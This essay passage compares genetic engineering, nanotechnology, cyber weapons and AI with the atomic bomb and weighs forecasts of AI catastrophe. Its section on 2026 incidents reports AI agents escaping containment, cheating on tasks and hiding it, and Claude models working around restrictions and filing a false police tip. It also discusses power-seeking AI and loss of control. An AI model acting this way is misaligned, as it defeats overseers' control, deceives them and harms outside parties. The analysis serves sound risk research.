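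In 1950 Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". This did not happen in the twentieth century. The American unemployment rate was about 4 per cent in both 1948 and 1999, and the number of people with jobs more than doubled between those years. Wiener was more accurate about which work would lose its value. Computers replaced people who did calculations by hand, and later many clerks, typists and telephone operators. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, wages fell for American men without a college degree, and many economists count computers among the causes. Pessimists Archive concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true, which fits his forecast of mass unemployment. The New York Review of Books credits his books with some accuracy about the economic effects of computers, which fits his account of routine work, but neither assessment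 shows what will happen when machines can do work that is not routine.

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would play his "imitation game" so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling it from a person after five minutes. No computer could reliably do that in 2000. By 1952 he was saying it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass his test. In the late 2010s, Oxford University Press saw no reason to doubt the later estimate and thought the time to plan for dangerous AI was far off, "if it ever comes at all".

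In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had questioners hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a computer at once. The questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Gonçalves would not accept this as Turing's test, because he thinks Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse without special preparation, and the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character. Even so, a machine had met the numerical standard Turing set in 1950, about twenty-five years later than he first expected and twenty-seven years before his revised date.

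## Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and cyber weapons

Norbert Wiener protested alone when he refused to share his missile work. In 1974 a group of biologists persuaded their whole field to stop certain experiments, and people soon compared them with the atomic physicists. People later compared nanotechnology and cyber weapons with the atomic bomb too, for different reasons.

### The moratorium of 1974

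In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University made recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put this DNA into living *E. coli*. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that another biologist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns and that Berg dropped the experiment after discussing the hazards with colleagues. They feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and give them cancer.

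A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, which could join DNA from any two organisms. Biologists who heard him voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy set up a committee under Berg that included Baltimore and Zinder. In July 1974 the committee's paper, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off some experiments, such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

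According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not tried to police themselves in this way since physicists tried to keep fission research secret in 1939. This comparison is a form of the project claim, but the biologists had an easier task. Szilard needed secrecy, so he could approach only people he trusted, and a single group that wanted credit could ruin the plan. Berg's committee made its request openly and in peacetime, and anyone who ignored it would have had to publish evidence of having done so.

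The two episodes are among only six cases in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. Such restraint seems more likely when the field is small, respected scientists support restraint, and the government looks ready to step in, as was all true of biology in 1974.

### Chargaff, Sinsheimer and the two nuclei

Some biologists thought a pause was not enough. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA had helped others work out its structure, wrote to *Science* in 1976 that people could stop splitting the atom, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He later wrote that the two fateful discoveries of his lifetime both involved mistreating a nucleus, the atom's in one case and the cell's in the other.

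Chargaff's serious argument was that an escaped organism, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, can keep reproducing after its maker is dead. The use of the word "nucleus" for both atoms and cells doesn't show that the technologies are alike, and the bacteria in most of these genetic engineering experiments have no nucleus.

Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, made a more careful comparison. He wrote in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* that physics and biology had found "the core of matter and energy and the core of life", but he took his precedent from the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Governments had restricted those tests because they exposed people to a hazard they had not chosen. He argued that recombinant DNA might also expose people to such a hazard, and that the harm could be irreversible. This was a sound reason for precautions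 if the organisms really were dangerous.

Sinsheimer also questioned whether scientists should seek some kinds of knowledge at all. One of his examples was research into cheaper ways of separating isotopes, which would make electricity slightly cheaper and bombs far easier to build. In *The Presumptions of Science* (1978), he called such knowledge "inopportune", meaning that society might acquire it too soon.

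Dixon (1975) used the comparison more loosely in *Tinkering with genes*, pointing out that pure research in physics had led to the Hiroshima bomb and that pure research in biology had now made it possible to redesign living things. This parallel shows only that pure research can have large consequences.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded by atomic scientists, came closest to the magnitude claim. Its *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) warned that the deliberate spread of biological weapons might before long "rival that of nuclear weapons", since the techniques could reach individual researchers as well as governments. FAS thought the nuclear problem was at least clear, because the solution was to avoid using the weapons, whereas with genetic engineering even well-meaning people might cause a disaster by accident.

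A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that nothing since the early atomic weapons had caused as much dismay as genetic engineering, but thought the fear excessive. The reviewer argued that livestock breeders already had simpler and cheaper ways of altering a species, and nobody had used them to commit atrocities on people. This argument counters fears about redesigning human beings, but not fears about germs, which can spread without anyone's help.

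### The Asilomar rules

On 24 February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that they were excited by the science and terrified of accidentally creating a disease. Most were molecular biologists. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* records that nobody came from epidemiology, ecology or ethics, although the main question was whether a new germ could spread.

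Berg later observed that the scientists recognised the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. They finally agreed to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and match the precautions to it. The resulting rules had four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and sealed cabinets. They also required biological containment, which meant using strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

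The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made the rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Chargaff had wanted an arrangement much closer to the Manhattan Project. He proposed a federal monopoly on genetic engineering, with all the research eventually done in one place, such as the army's former biological weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick. The government did not adopt his plan.

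The rules soon became looser. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Virologists then fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. The NIH began relaxing the rules substantially in 1979, and by 2015, according to Grace, they placed few constraints on the research. Bacteria with a human gene had been making insulin for diabetics since the early 1980s.

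### False alarm or successful precaution?

According to MIRI, which published Grace's study, her view is that the dangers that prompted the conference "turned out to be effectively nonexistent". Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued at the time that altered bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones, and laboratory mutants were already known to be weak. But biologists had not yet learned how often DNA moves between species in nature, and few people at Asilomar had the training to judge how a disease would spread.

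No outbreak is known to have occurred after the rules were relaxed and thousands of laboratories stopped using strict containment. If the earlier precautions had been preventing an epidemic, some outbreaks should have followed. Their absence is strong evidence that ordinary experiments with *E. coli* were never very dangerous.

That does not make the pause a mistake, since it lasted about seven months and gave scientists time to examine a danger that nobody could then rule out. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both consider better laboratory safety one of the pause's most important results. The argument that followed did more harm than the pause. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon turned against it, and one scientist quoted in Distillations, a history of science magazine, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". By 1977 Berg himself found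 the exercise in public policy "nightmarish and disastrous".

According to *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, the approach largely equated safety with physical containment, which is little help with crops and other organisms that people intend to release.

The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning them but secretly built an enormous programme in which scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace four decades later that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. The FAS's warning about weapons has therefore not come true so far, but the harmlessness of laboratory *E. coli* is not evidence against it.

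### Joy and weapons that need only knowledge

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, largely contrasted new technologies with the bomb in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely protected information, while biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale work. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large plants. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", he wrote, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction.

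His other reason for alarm was self-replication. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined assemblers, machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler noted that devastating the earth with bombs would take rare isotopes, but a single self-replicating speck of ordinary elements might be enough. In his example, a replicator copied itself every thousand seconds, and its descendants would outweigh the earth in less than two days if nothing limited them. People called this the "grey goo" problem.

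Self-replicating nanomachines would double in number repeatedly, like the reactions in a nuclear chain reaction, but they would have to find materials and energy at every step. In 2000 the researcher Robert Freitas calculated that fast replicators would give off enough heat for people to notice them. Replicators slow enough to escape notice would need about twenty months to consume the living world, which would still be a catastrophe but would leave time to respond.

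Joy thought commercial competition would keep work on these technologies going, as momentum had helped to do for the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous research. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, made on the reasoning that they would be hard to invent but easy for others to copy.

He admitted that checking compliance would be harder than it had been with nuclear weapons, because nuclear tests are easy to detect and military nuclear work was fairly separate from civilian work. The new research would take place in ordinary companies, so inspectors would need access to private laboratories and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code and report colleagues who broke it. But his main precedent, the American decision to give up biological weapons, was weaker than he made it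 sound. It shows that a country can give up a weapon, but not that it can tell whether others have done the same. The biological weapons treaty has no system of inspection, and Russia acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet programme had violated it.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home. The enthusiasts had looked only at the technology, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Brown and Duguid thought similar forces were already at work on genetic engineering, where consumer boycotts had forced companies to retreat.

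They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", that is, of assuming that every step after the first is easy. Simulations had shown that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had a detailed plan for making one. A warning like Joy's could also prevent the future it described by provoking people to act.

This is a good criticism of Joy's timetable but a weaker answer to his point about materials. Regulators could slow nuclear power because reactors are large, expensive and dependent on special fuel, and boycotts work on companies that need customers. Neither regulation nor boycotts would stop someone who wanted to cause harm and needed only knowledge.

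Joy thought assemblers would quite likely be achieved within twenty years, but nobody has built one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued they were impossible, because a molecular arm would be too thick to place single atoms and the atoms would stick to it. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-replicating machines would arrive in the foreseeable future. Nanotechnology came to mean new materials, coatings and ways of delivering drugs, and regulators concentrated on whether tiny particles were toxic. Brown and Duguid were much less accurate about AI. They thought machines would lack common sense for a long time because machines could not learn in any significant way, but machines now learn well enough to converse and write software.

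Joy's fears about biology have held up better than his fears about nanotechnology. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. They needed no rare materials or large facility, but they did need years of laboratory experience, so Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" is an overstatement. Some scientists also support relinquishing narrow areas of research. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating "mirror" bacteria, warned against making them. Such bacteria would be built from mirror images of natural molecules and might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

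### Stuxnet and August 1945

Joy did not extend his warning to computer viruses. He had spent much of his career working on networks, and thought that a virus replicating out of control could at worst disable a computer or a network. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had physically damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges. According to widespread reports, the United States and Israel made it.

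Commentators were already talking of a digital Pearl Harbor, and some now spoke of a digital Hiroshima. In *Vanity Fair* in 2011, the journalist Michael Joseph Gross called Stuxnet the Hiroshima of cyber-war. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, said it had a whiff of August 1945 because somebody had used a new kind of weapon, which would not go back in its box.

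Hayden's comparison was about crossing a threshold, and he was largely right that Stuxnet had crossed one. States and criminals have since attacked many physical services through computers. Unlike bombs, cyber weapons also spread when they are used, because an attack can give the victim a copy. In 2017 hackers published a tool stolen from the NSA, and both North Korea and Russia soon used it in attacks. But the comparison with Hiroshima was wildly wrong about magnitude, since Stuxnet killed nobody and Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months.

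In "Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?" (2011), the political scientist Joseph Nye asked which parts of the nuclear experience were still useful. He first noted that, unlike nuclear weapons, cyber weapons are cheap, private groups can use them, attackers can hide their identity, and the damage can range from trivial to severe. He wrote, borrowing a comparison from the analyst Martin Libicki, that losing computer networks might return a country to the economy of the 1990s, whereas a major nuclear war could return it to the Stone Age.

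The lessons Nye kept were about how governments learn. Early nuclear strategy quickly became outdated as the technology changed, and he expected this to happen again. The superpowers took years to develop common ideas about deterrence, which had never depended on retaliation alone. A good defence can discourage an attacker by making success unlikely, which matters more when nobody is sure whom to punish. Nye also recommended starting arms control where rivals have a common interest against a third party. The superpowers had worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and he thought states might cooperate first against cybercriminals.

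This modest use of the analogy has been more successful than comparisons with Hiroshima. Governments have not agreed on a general ban on cyber weapons, but the United Nations adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, and more than sixty countries signed it the next year. Critics fear that repressive governments will use it to justify surveillance.

Cyberattacks have done great financial damage but caused few known deaths. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. The NotPetya attack of June 2017, also Russian, spread from Ukraine around the world and cost about $10 billion by an American government estimate. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Deaths are harder to trace, because an attack on a hospital kills by delaying treatment. A London hospital trust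 confirmed in 2025 that an attack on its blood-testing service the year before had contributed to one patient's death. There have probably been others, but no known cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale of Hiroshima.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test of cyber weapons, since Russia had capable hackers and little reason to hold back. Its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems at the start, but missiles and drones did far more harm to the electricity grid than hacking did. Engineers can often restore a hacked system within hours or days, while replacing a transformer destroyed by a missile takes longer.

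### What three cases can show

| Technology | Feature compared with the bomb | Response | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Basic science gives people great power, which might harm bystanders | A pause, then containment rules | Scientists tested the main fear and relaxed the rules; weapons remain a concern |
| Nanotechnology | Runaway destruction, but without rare materials | Research continued, with rules on toxic particles | Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler |
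| Cyber weapons | First use of a new kind of weapon | Better defences, military cyber units and limited agreements | Frequent attacks, heavy costs and few known deaths |

None of the three has caused a catastrophe like nuclear war, but the reasons differ. Researchers did the feared recombinant DNA experiments many times without causing an epidemic. States have used cyber weapons, which did less damage than the comparison with the atomic bomb suggested. The absence of grey goo is much weaker evidence that the fears were exaggerated, because the machines that might cause it do not exist.

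Three cases would prove little even if they were all alike. If each technology had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, all three would still turn out safely about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If each had a 50 per cent chance, all three would turn out safely one time in eight. The record is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who treats a comparison with the bomb as proof of disaster, but it cannot show that the next danger is small.

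The comparison with the atomic bomb is useful for deciding what to find out about a new technology. Biologists could start with weakened bacteria and mice, and computer engineers could repair systems after each attack. Both groups learned from tests or failures that were small enough to survive. Developers of a technology whose first serious accident was very large would not have that advantage.

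The cases also show how much nuclear control depends on uranium and plutonium. Regulators found no equivalent material in genes, molecules or computer code. The NIH instead used its grants to enforce its rules, which worked well in universities but left compliance voluntary for private companies. These three cases provide little evidence about whether regulators could control a future technology that does depend on something scarce that inspectors can count.

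## Is AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons?

On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes the whole message, which also recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflicted with human survival, and that people might be unable to stop it. Musk was therefore talking about a machine nobody had built, and he qualified his warning with "potentially". *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes a stronger claim he made later, that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons.

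On 28 July 2015, AI researchers at a conference in Buenos Aires released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on offensive weapons that attack without meaningful human control. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015), 2,981 AI and robotics researchers signed it. The letter repeats a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, "after gunpowder and nuclear arms". That description is about changes in how armies fight and doesn't imply that the weapons are equally destructive, since gunpowder did not destroy cities in an instant. The researchers also contrasted autonomous weapons with nuclear ones, arguing that autonomous weapons need no costly or rare materials and would become as common as Kalashnikov rifles.

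Asaro (2015), in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, came closer to claiming that the two dangers are similar in magnitude, linking the letter to the seventieth anniversary of the atomic bombings. But a small armed drone kills a few people at most. To kill 110,000 people, the lower common estimate of deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, an attacker would have to build, transport and launch an enormous swarm. By many estimates, drones were causing most front-line casualties in Ukraine by 2025, though people still steered most of the drones.

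On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. As quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), it reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probabilities, so someone who thought nuclear war was ten times more likely than an AI catastrophe could have signed it.

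Bengio made a different comparison in September 2026, about the need for international control. According to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge", and asked for treaties and institutions to govern it. Four days later, the Norwegian site Digi.no shortened this to the headline *– KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* (2026), meaning "AI is like nuclear weapons". Bengio did mention the destruction of humanity in the interview, but he called it "an extreme" and added that shutting down a banking system would be very serious too.

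### Could AI kill as many people?

None of these remarks sets out a full argument, but one is easy to reconstruct. The argument is that AI could somehow kill as many people as nuclear weapons could, that the chance of this is too large to ignore, and that preventing it therefore deserves a similar priority to preventing nuclear war.

Killing as many people as nuclear weapons could mean anything from the death toll of the 1945 atomic bombings to the hundreds of millions or billions who might die in a large nuclear war. Forecasters usually ask about either an event that kills a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, or extinction.

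Of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, disease has the clearest precedent. The natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, so the argument depends only on an AI system helping someone make a worse germ. *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) includes an unstoppable disease designed by AI among the scenarios that worry researchers. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 threats to health in this century and said two had "extinction potential": malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The commission thought both had a low probability.

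It is uncertain how much AI would help an attacker. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, with questions matched to each expert's speciality. But in a randomised trial that summer, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models in that trial are now well over a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

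AI could also contribute to a war. If a commander started a nuclear exchange on bad advice from an AI system, the deaths would come from nuclear weapons. That war would belong in estimates of the danger from both AI and nuclear weapons, so adding the two estimates would count it twice.

Loss of control, the route Bostrom described, is the most disputed. In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided it into six steps. By 2070 people become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and they have strong incentives to do so. Systems that do not seek power against their makers' wishes prove much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. Some of the latter cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith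 gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He later raised his overall estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. If each of his six original figures had been a quarter lower, the original estimate would have been less than 1 per cent.

Nobody can measure the quantities that Carlsmith multiplied. Frisch and Peierls could estimate the size of a bomb from the physics of uranium, and although their figure was much too low, experiments could correct it. The lack of measurements weakens the claim about the magnitude of AI's danger, but it also partly weakens the claim about nuclear war. Physicists can predict the force of one explosion, but the death toll of a war also depends on what leaders decide and which targets burn. Estimates of that toll vary enormously.

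The more important difference is that nuclear weapons could already kill hundreds of millions of people. Nine countries have about 12,000 warheads between them and could launch some within minutes. No AI system is known to be capable of comparable harm.

### How likely is it?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, has gathered most of the comparable estimates. In 2022 it held a tournament that covered both AI and nuclear risks. The participants included specialists in each field and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute surveyed nuclear experts in 2024. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers of a panel of AI experts from May and June 2026, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the answers of four leading AI models to similar questions that September.

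*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares 241 language models' estimates of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power with those of 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The figures below are medians.

| Date | Who answered | Event | AI | Nuclear war, or all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
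| November 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | 10% | Not asked |
| September 2026 | Four leading AI models | A tenth of humanity dies, by 2050 | 6% | 8.5% (all causes) |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | A tenth of humanity dies, by 2050 | 2% | 4.2% (all causes) |
| 2024 | Nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people, by 2045 | Not asked | 5% (nuclear) |
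| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | Specialists in each field | A tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | 12% | 8% (nuclear) |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dies, by 2100 | 2% | 4% (nuclear) |
| 2022 | Specialists in each field | Extinction, by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% (nuclear) |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% (nuclear) |

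Only the 2022 tournament included forecasts for AI and nuclear war in the same terms. AI specialists gave AI a higher chance of killing a tenth of humanity than nuclear specialists gave nuclear war, but superforecasters thought nuclear war was the more likely of the two to do so. Among both specialists and superforecasters, the estimated chance of extinction was about five times as high for AI as for nuclear war. This makes sense because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whereas an AI system that had taken control could keep acting against them. Specialists may have given higher figures than superforecasters because they know more, or because people who worry about a danger are more likely to specialise in it.

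In the 2026 survey, the AI experts' estimates imply that AI accounts for about half of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2050, with nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes making up the rest. The chance they gave of an AI catastrophe by 2050 depended on how fast AI improves. It was 1 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 5 per cent if by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

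The language models' answers add little independent evidence. Eighteen per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, but neither people nor AI models have a track record of predicting catastrophes of this kind.

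Some people in the field give much higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date, according to Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

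Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. In response, the economist Harford (2026) complains in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make such numbers up. According to Digi.no, Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but that the chance was very hard to calculate.

There is good evidence for Harford's complaint. In the 2023 survey, some researchers answered a narrower question, which asked how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives another example from the same survey, in which two ways of asking when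 machines would be able to do people's work produced medians more than 69 years apart.

Discussion doesn't seem to settle the disagreement about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. These estimates are too unreliable to establish whether AI or nuclear war is more dangerous. But anyone who calls the risk from AI negligible has to explain why the true figure must be at the low end, and disagreement among informed people doesn't show that it is.

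Some estimates of catastrophe from AI include outcomes less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. The paper's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a series of expensive cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 per cent, and people sometimes report this as his estimate of extinction.

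### A technology without a Hiroshima

One difference Klyman and Piliero list between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". One reply is that nuclear weapons had not done so either when Franck's group wrote its report in June 1945. The report's warning was still correct. But Franck's group knew how much energy a bomb was expected to release, and a test five weeks later confirmed it. People who warn about superintelligence have no comparable test, and a full-scale one would cause the disaster they warn about.

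The lack of a disaster so far is strong evidence that recent AI systems were not extremely dangerous in ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence about more capable systems, just as years of using dynamite safely would not have shown how dangerous uranium could be.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a more general reason to expect AI to be manageable. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and changing how people and institutions work, which is slow. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hospitals, banks and armies will be even slower to hand important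 decisions to AI, because mistakes there do serious harm and are often illegal.

This gives society time to find problems while they are small. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a powerful system given a badly chosen goal would destroy humanity, because nobody would put a system in charge of anything important before it had worked reliably on lesser tasks. They do not rule out catastrophe, and they recommend spending on defences that work against many threats. They object to treating AI as a weapon to be kept from spreading, partly because that would leave a few companies with most of the power.

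Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for accidents in ordinary use and weaker for attacks, since a terrorist doesn't have to wait for hospitals to redesign their procedures. They answer that defenders can use AI too, for example to find and repair flaws in software before attackers exploit them. That is plausible for software, which engineers can repair quickly, but an epidemic may spread before anyone makes a vaccine.

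Some of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to provoke strict rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If disasters grow gradually, Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more likely to be right. The danger is greatest if a system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, because its earlier good behaviour would be misleading.

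### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* said that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. Bengio called the danger "real and imminent", though he also called the future uncertain.

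OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. "Managing frontier AI risk" (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company now trains such models without live internet access and continually tests the containment with its strongest models. OpenAI can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

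Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reported in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

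These incidents weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expected people to decide when a system could be trusted with something important, but during development and testing, these systems did things that nobody had authorised. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not prevent such actions.

The incidents also partly support their view. The systems did little damage, and the companies eventually discovered what had happened and changed their procedures. Whether those procedures would work against a more capable system depends largely on detection, since being able to stop a model in 35 seconds is of little use if nobody notices the problem for two months.

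Bengio and others have described AI agents that broke rules to complete or cheat on a task. Such behavior is one part of a loss of control. None of these incidents shows a system that could have held on to power, and none caused anything close to the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step.

### Should the two have similar priority?

If the AI experts' 2 per cent estimate for 2050 is right, AI's expected death toll is at least 16 million, which is 2 per cent of a tenth of the world's population. Even a tenth of that toll would justify a serious effort at prevention. The extinction statement of 2023 is therefore much easier to defend than Musk's remark, because AI could be several times less dangerous than nuclear weapons and still deserve to be a global priority.

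Priority also depends on how much good an effort can do. The *Lancet* commission put AI and nuclear war in a special category because they could cause extinction, but it found that obesity accounts for the largest avoidable burden of ill health, at about 23 billion years of healthy life by 2100. Governments have decades of experience using treaties, hotlines and locks on weapons to reduce the risk of nuclear war, while researchers still disagree about which precautions work for AI. This could mean that money spent on AI safety is more likely to be wasted, or that early research is especially valuable because so little exists.

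### Rutherford's error as an argument about AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, often tells the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction, including in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He uses it to warn against betting that AI will never match human abilities.

The inference is sound against the claim that machines will never do something because present methods fail. Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrong to rule out the goal. Brown and Duguid made a similar mistake about machine learning in 2000.

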